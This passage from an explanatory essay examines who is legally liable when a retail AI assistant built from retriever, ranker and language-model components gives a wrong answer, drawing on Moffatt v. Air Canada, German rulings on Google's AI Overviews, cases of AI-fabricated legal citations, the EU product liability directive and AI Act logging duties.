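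The Berlin court also left open what an operator must do after a warning, because the perfume company made clear that it wasn't accusing the search company of ignoring one. Grünecker thinks this question may matter more in practice than who counts as the author, and advises companies to make sure they can trace an answer to its sources when somebody complains.

### The airline that answered for its chatbot

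The best-known ruling about a company's own assistant comes from Canada and involves a problem much like the shop's. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused the refund.

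In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

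Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Nobody established whether it searched the website, whether it used a language model, or where the 90 days came from. The decision doesn't depend on any of that, since the airline owed its customer reasonable care and hadn't taken it. The decision shows how one tribunal reasoned about a small claim. It isn't a court decision, as Business Law Today points out, and it doesn't settle the law for Canada.

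In Munich, the publisher could get an injunction without showing that Google had been careless, whereas Moffatt had to show negligence, reasonable reliance and a loss. Under Moffatt's standard, the shop's customer has to pass a but-for test of her own. If she asked on day 5, believed the answer and came back on day 20, she lost a refund she could have had. If she first asked on day 16, the 14 days were already over, so she lost little more than the time it took to go to the shop.

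American law is less settled. Google failed on 24 July 2026 to end the activist Robby Starbuck's case about false statements from its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't make Google liable. American defamation claims generally require at least negligence by the publisher, so evidence about what a company knew of a faulty stage, and whether it could easily have fixed it, may matter more in American cases than it did in Munich.

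No court or tribunal in these rulings divided responsibility among component suppliers. The case against Google concerned its own search product, and Air Canada was the only defendant in its case. A dispute between the shop's search supplier and its model provider would raise questions these judges did not have to answer.

### When the user should have checked

Moffatt's tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. Courts expect much more from lawyers.

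In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales considered together two cases, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, that involved suspected AI-generated citations. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources, and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

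In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an American case from May 2025, a lawyer used several AI tools, including legal research products, to prepare an outline. Lawyers at a second firm used the outline in a brief without checking the citations. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and a retired judge acting as special master ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

Neither ruling depended on which stage of a tool had failed. A lawyer has a professional duty to check citations and can look one up in minutes. The shop's customer has no such duty, and the page she would need to check may be the one the retriever couldn't find.

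A user can also cause a bad output on purpose. In a German copyright case (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the court held the operators of a language model responsible for outputs that infringed copyright, because they controlled what happened. Under the ruling, responsibility can pass to a user who provokes the output, but a simple prompt isn't enough. An appeal was pending. On this reasoning, a customer who tricks the shop's assistant into promising a 365-day return period would have a weak claim, but one who just asks about sale items and gets a wrong answer would not.

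### Who holds the trace

Moffatt's evidence was a screenshot. The Munich publisher had a printout of a later results page and emails with copies of the Overviews attached. People outside a company rarely have better evidence, and a screenshot shows only the answer and perhaps some links.

The Berlin court noted that the system generates new text for each query, so repeating a query may not produce the same answer. In the Munich case, the disputed text had disappeared by the time of the hearing, and newer Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other company.

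Google disputed that the original Overviews had appeared, saying it had no knowledge of them. The court accepted the publisher's copies without deciding whether an operator may plead ignorance about its own system. Screenshots are easy to fake, as Google complained in 2024, so a stored trace would also protect an honest company.

The shop can store whatever passes through its own code, including the ranker's output and the exact prompt. It can't see inside a hosted model, and the provider may replace the model without keeping the old version available for reruns. If the retriever and ranker come as a single service, the shop may receive only the final six passages, and would then have to trust the supplier's account of whether the service was at fault.

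To avoid this, the shop needs a contract that gives it the intermediate lists, the model versions and notice of any change. It should ask for these terms before signing, because a supplier has little reason to hand over the records once a dispute has started.

### EU product liability from 9 December 2026

The European Union has rewritten its rules on defective products with software in mind. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a person can claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless.

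Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier ones. An assistant that the shop launched in the summer therefore stays under the old rules. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so the law will be less clear in a country that misses the deadline.

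The new rules won't help the customer who lost her refund, because they cover only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. She would have to rely on contract law or other national rules, which the directive leaves in place.

Suppose instead that the assistant tells a customer a lamp takes a 100-watt bulb. The manual gives a limit of 40 watts, but the ranker cut that page and the generator answered from the page for another lamp. The lamp overheats and causes €3,000 of damage to the customer's furniture.

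The directive counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice on the directive's publication, recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The shop would probably count as a manufacturer too, because it assembled the assistant and offers it under its own name. A hosted ranker or language model probably counts as a component, since the definition includes digital services that the product needs to perform one of its functions.

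Under the same recital, information isn't itself a product, so the shop could argue that bad information, not defective software, harmed the customer. The customer could reply that an assistant that confuses two lamps lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts will have to decide which argument is right.

If she gets past that point, the rules work as follows:

1. The shop is liable for the defective product, including damage that a component caused, if it integrated that component or agreed to its integration.
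2. The maker of a defective component is liable as well, if the component made the whole product defective.
3. The component maker escapes if it proves that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions.
4. If several companies are liable, the customer can claim the full €3,000 from any one of them.
5. The company that pays can seek money from the others under national law.

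The third rule covers the dispute over the cutoff. If the ranker put the right page seventh and the shop's setting allowed only six pages, the ranking supplier could argue that the shop's design caused the defect, but it would need the trace to prove this.

The customer can sue over the assistant as a whole, so she doesn't have to find the faulty stage. The faulty stage does matter when the shop tries to recover its €3,000 from its suppliers, but the directive doesn't define causation or set each supplier's share. If either of two faults alone would have caused the loss, a national court would have to decide whether both suppliers pay. The directive gives no basis for preferring the earliest-fault rule to a Shapley value.

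A product isn't legally defective merely because a better one exists. Comparing each stage with the best product on the market, or with a perfect one, can guide repairs, but it doesn't establish a legal defect.

No contract term can limit the shop's liability to the injured customer. But if a component is software from a small company, the shop can agree in advance never to claim money back from that company. A small ranking supplier might well insist on such a clause, and the shop would then bear the cost of the ranker's defects alone.

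### Evidence and how long to keep it

Under the directive, once the customer has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a log of 64 passages and their scores.

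If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that the defect or the link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

The Canadian tribunal did something similar on a smaller scale. Air Canada knew its own bereavement fares but gave no evidence of them, so the tribunal accepted the figure Moffatt remembered from a phone call.

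The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has, which may encourage companies to store little. But a company without traces can't rebut a presumption or show that a supplier was at fault. Keeping traces therefore seems the better choice for most deployers, even though a trace will sometimes prove the claim against them.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers that covers the information and technical access it needs to meet its own duties. Suppliers of free and open-source components are mostly exempt.

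These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should check which dates are in force. Since August 2025, a separate duty has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models.

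A returns assistant isn't a high-risk system, so the shop can decide what to log. Even where the logging duties apply, a deployer may meet them by keeping its logs for only six months. An injured person has three years to sue under the product liability directive, counted from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, so the logs may be gone by the time she sues. Keeping customers' questions for years creates privacy problems, so the shop might keep full traces only for answers that somebody has disputed.

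The AI Act also gives injured people little direct help. The Munich court did not rely on it because the only remedy it added to those in other laws was a complaint to a supervisory authority.

### Many hands

Philosophers worried that complex systems leave nobody accountable for harm long before retrieval pipelines existed. Helen Nissenbaum applied the phrase "the problem of many hands" to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people and organisations contribute to a system, each can blame the others, and the failure may not be explained by any one person's decision. The shop's case in which nobody is to blame under the but-for test is a small example.

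Nissenbaum recommended clearer standards of care and strict liability for producers, which makes them pay without proof of carelessness. She also separated compensation from accountability. A shop can refund its customer without finding out why the answer was wrong, and the next customer then gets the same wrong answer.

Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, even with little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and its makers.

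Air Canada's argument about checking the linked page would have put its customer in roughly that position. So would a job that requires an employee to approve hundreds of the shop's answers an hour. The lawyers with invented citations are a poor example because they had the time, skill and means to find the error.

A deployer can also become a crumple zone. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) describes how each company in the chain behind such a system tends to see only its immediate neighbours, a limit it calls the "accountability horizon". Control also tends to be concentrated in a few large providers, which set the terms for everyone who builds on them. The shop may know who provides its model but not what data the model was trained on or whose servers the ranker runs on, and it probably can't negotiate either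 contract.

Safety engineers' objection to single root causes supports the same conclusion, since some faults lie in how the parts fit together. The deployer may be the only party able to see those faults, because it combined the parts.

### Paying first and tracing afterwards

The case for holding the deployer liable, whichever stage failed, is mainly practical. The customer dealt with the deployer and can't see the pipeline. The deployer chose the components and can add a check, change a cutoff or withdraw the assistant. For a claim the size of Moffatt's, having an expert analyse the trace for a few hours would cost more than the damages.

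The methods for finding the stage that caused an error are also too unreliable for a customer's refund to depend on them. RAGEC's stage labels differed from those of its human annotators for more than four in ten errors. Some disagreements come from the choice of rule for assigning errors to stages, so better evidence won't resolve them.

The main objection is that if the shop always pays, a supplier with a defective product loses money only if customers leave or a contract makes it pay, which weakens its incentive to fix the product. A small shop that depends on one large model provider may be unable to leave or to negotiate such a contract. Grünecker also worries that treating every AI answer as the operator's own statement could lead companies to suppress lawful and useful answers. Google went further in Munich, arguing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court found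 that Google had offered nothing to support this claim.

Holding the supplier of the faulty component responsible puts the cost on the party that can fix the defect. This works best when the parties have agreed on what each stage should do and have kept full traces. But if the injured person must identify the faulty component before she can claim compensation, she faces three suppliers who each blame another, and she has no access to their logs.

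It is better for the deployer to compensate the customer first and trace the fault afterwards, which is close to what the EU directive provides for physical harm. The deployer is much better placed than the customer to dispute fault with the ranker's supplier. It can also dispute hundreds of errors together, so that mistakes in assigning blame may partly cancel out and a contract can specify how to share the total. For serious harm, the injured person should also be able to claim directly from the supplier, in case the deployer can't pay.

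This only works if the shop can actually recover its losses from the supplier. A shop that has waived its right to recover, or whose contract caps the model provider's liability at a month's fees, will pay for faults it can't see or repair. Its remaining options are to buy insurance, change supplier or let the assistant answer fewer questions.
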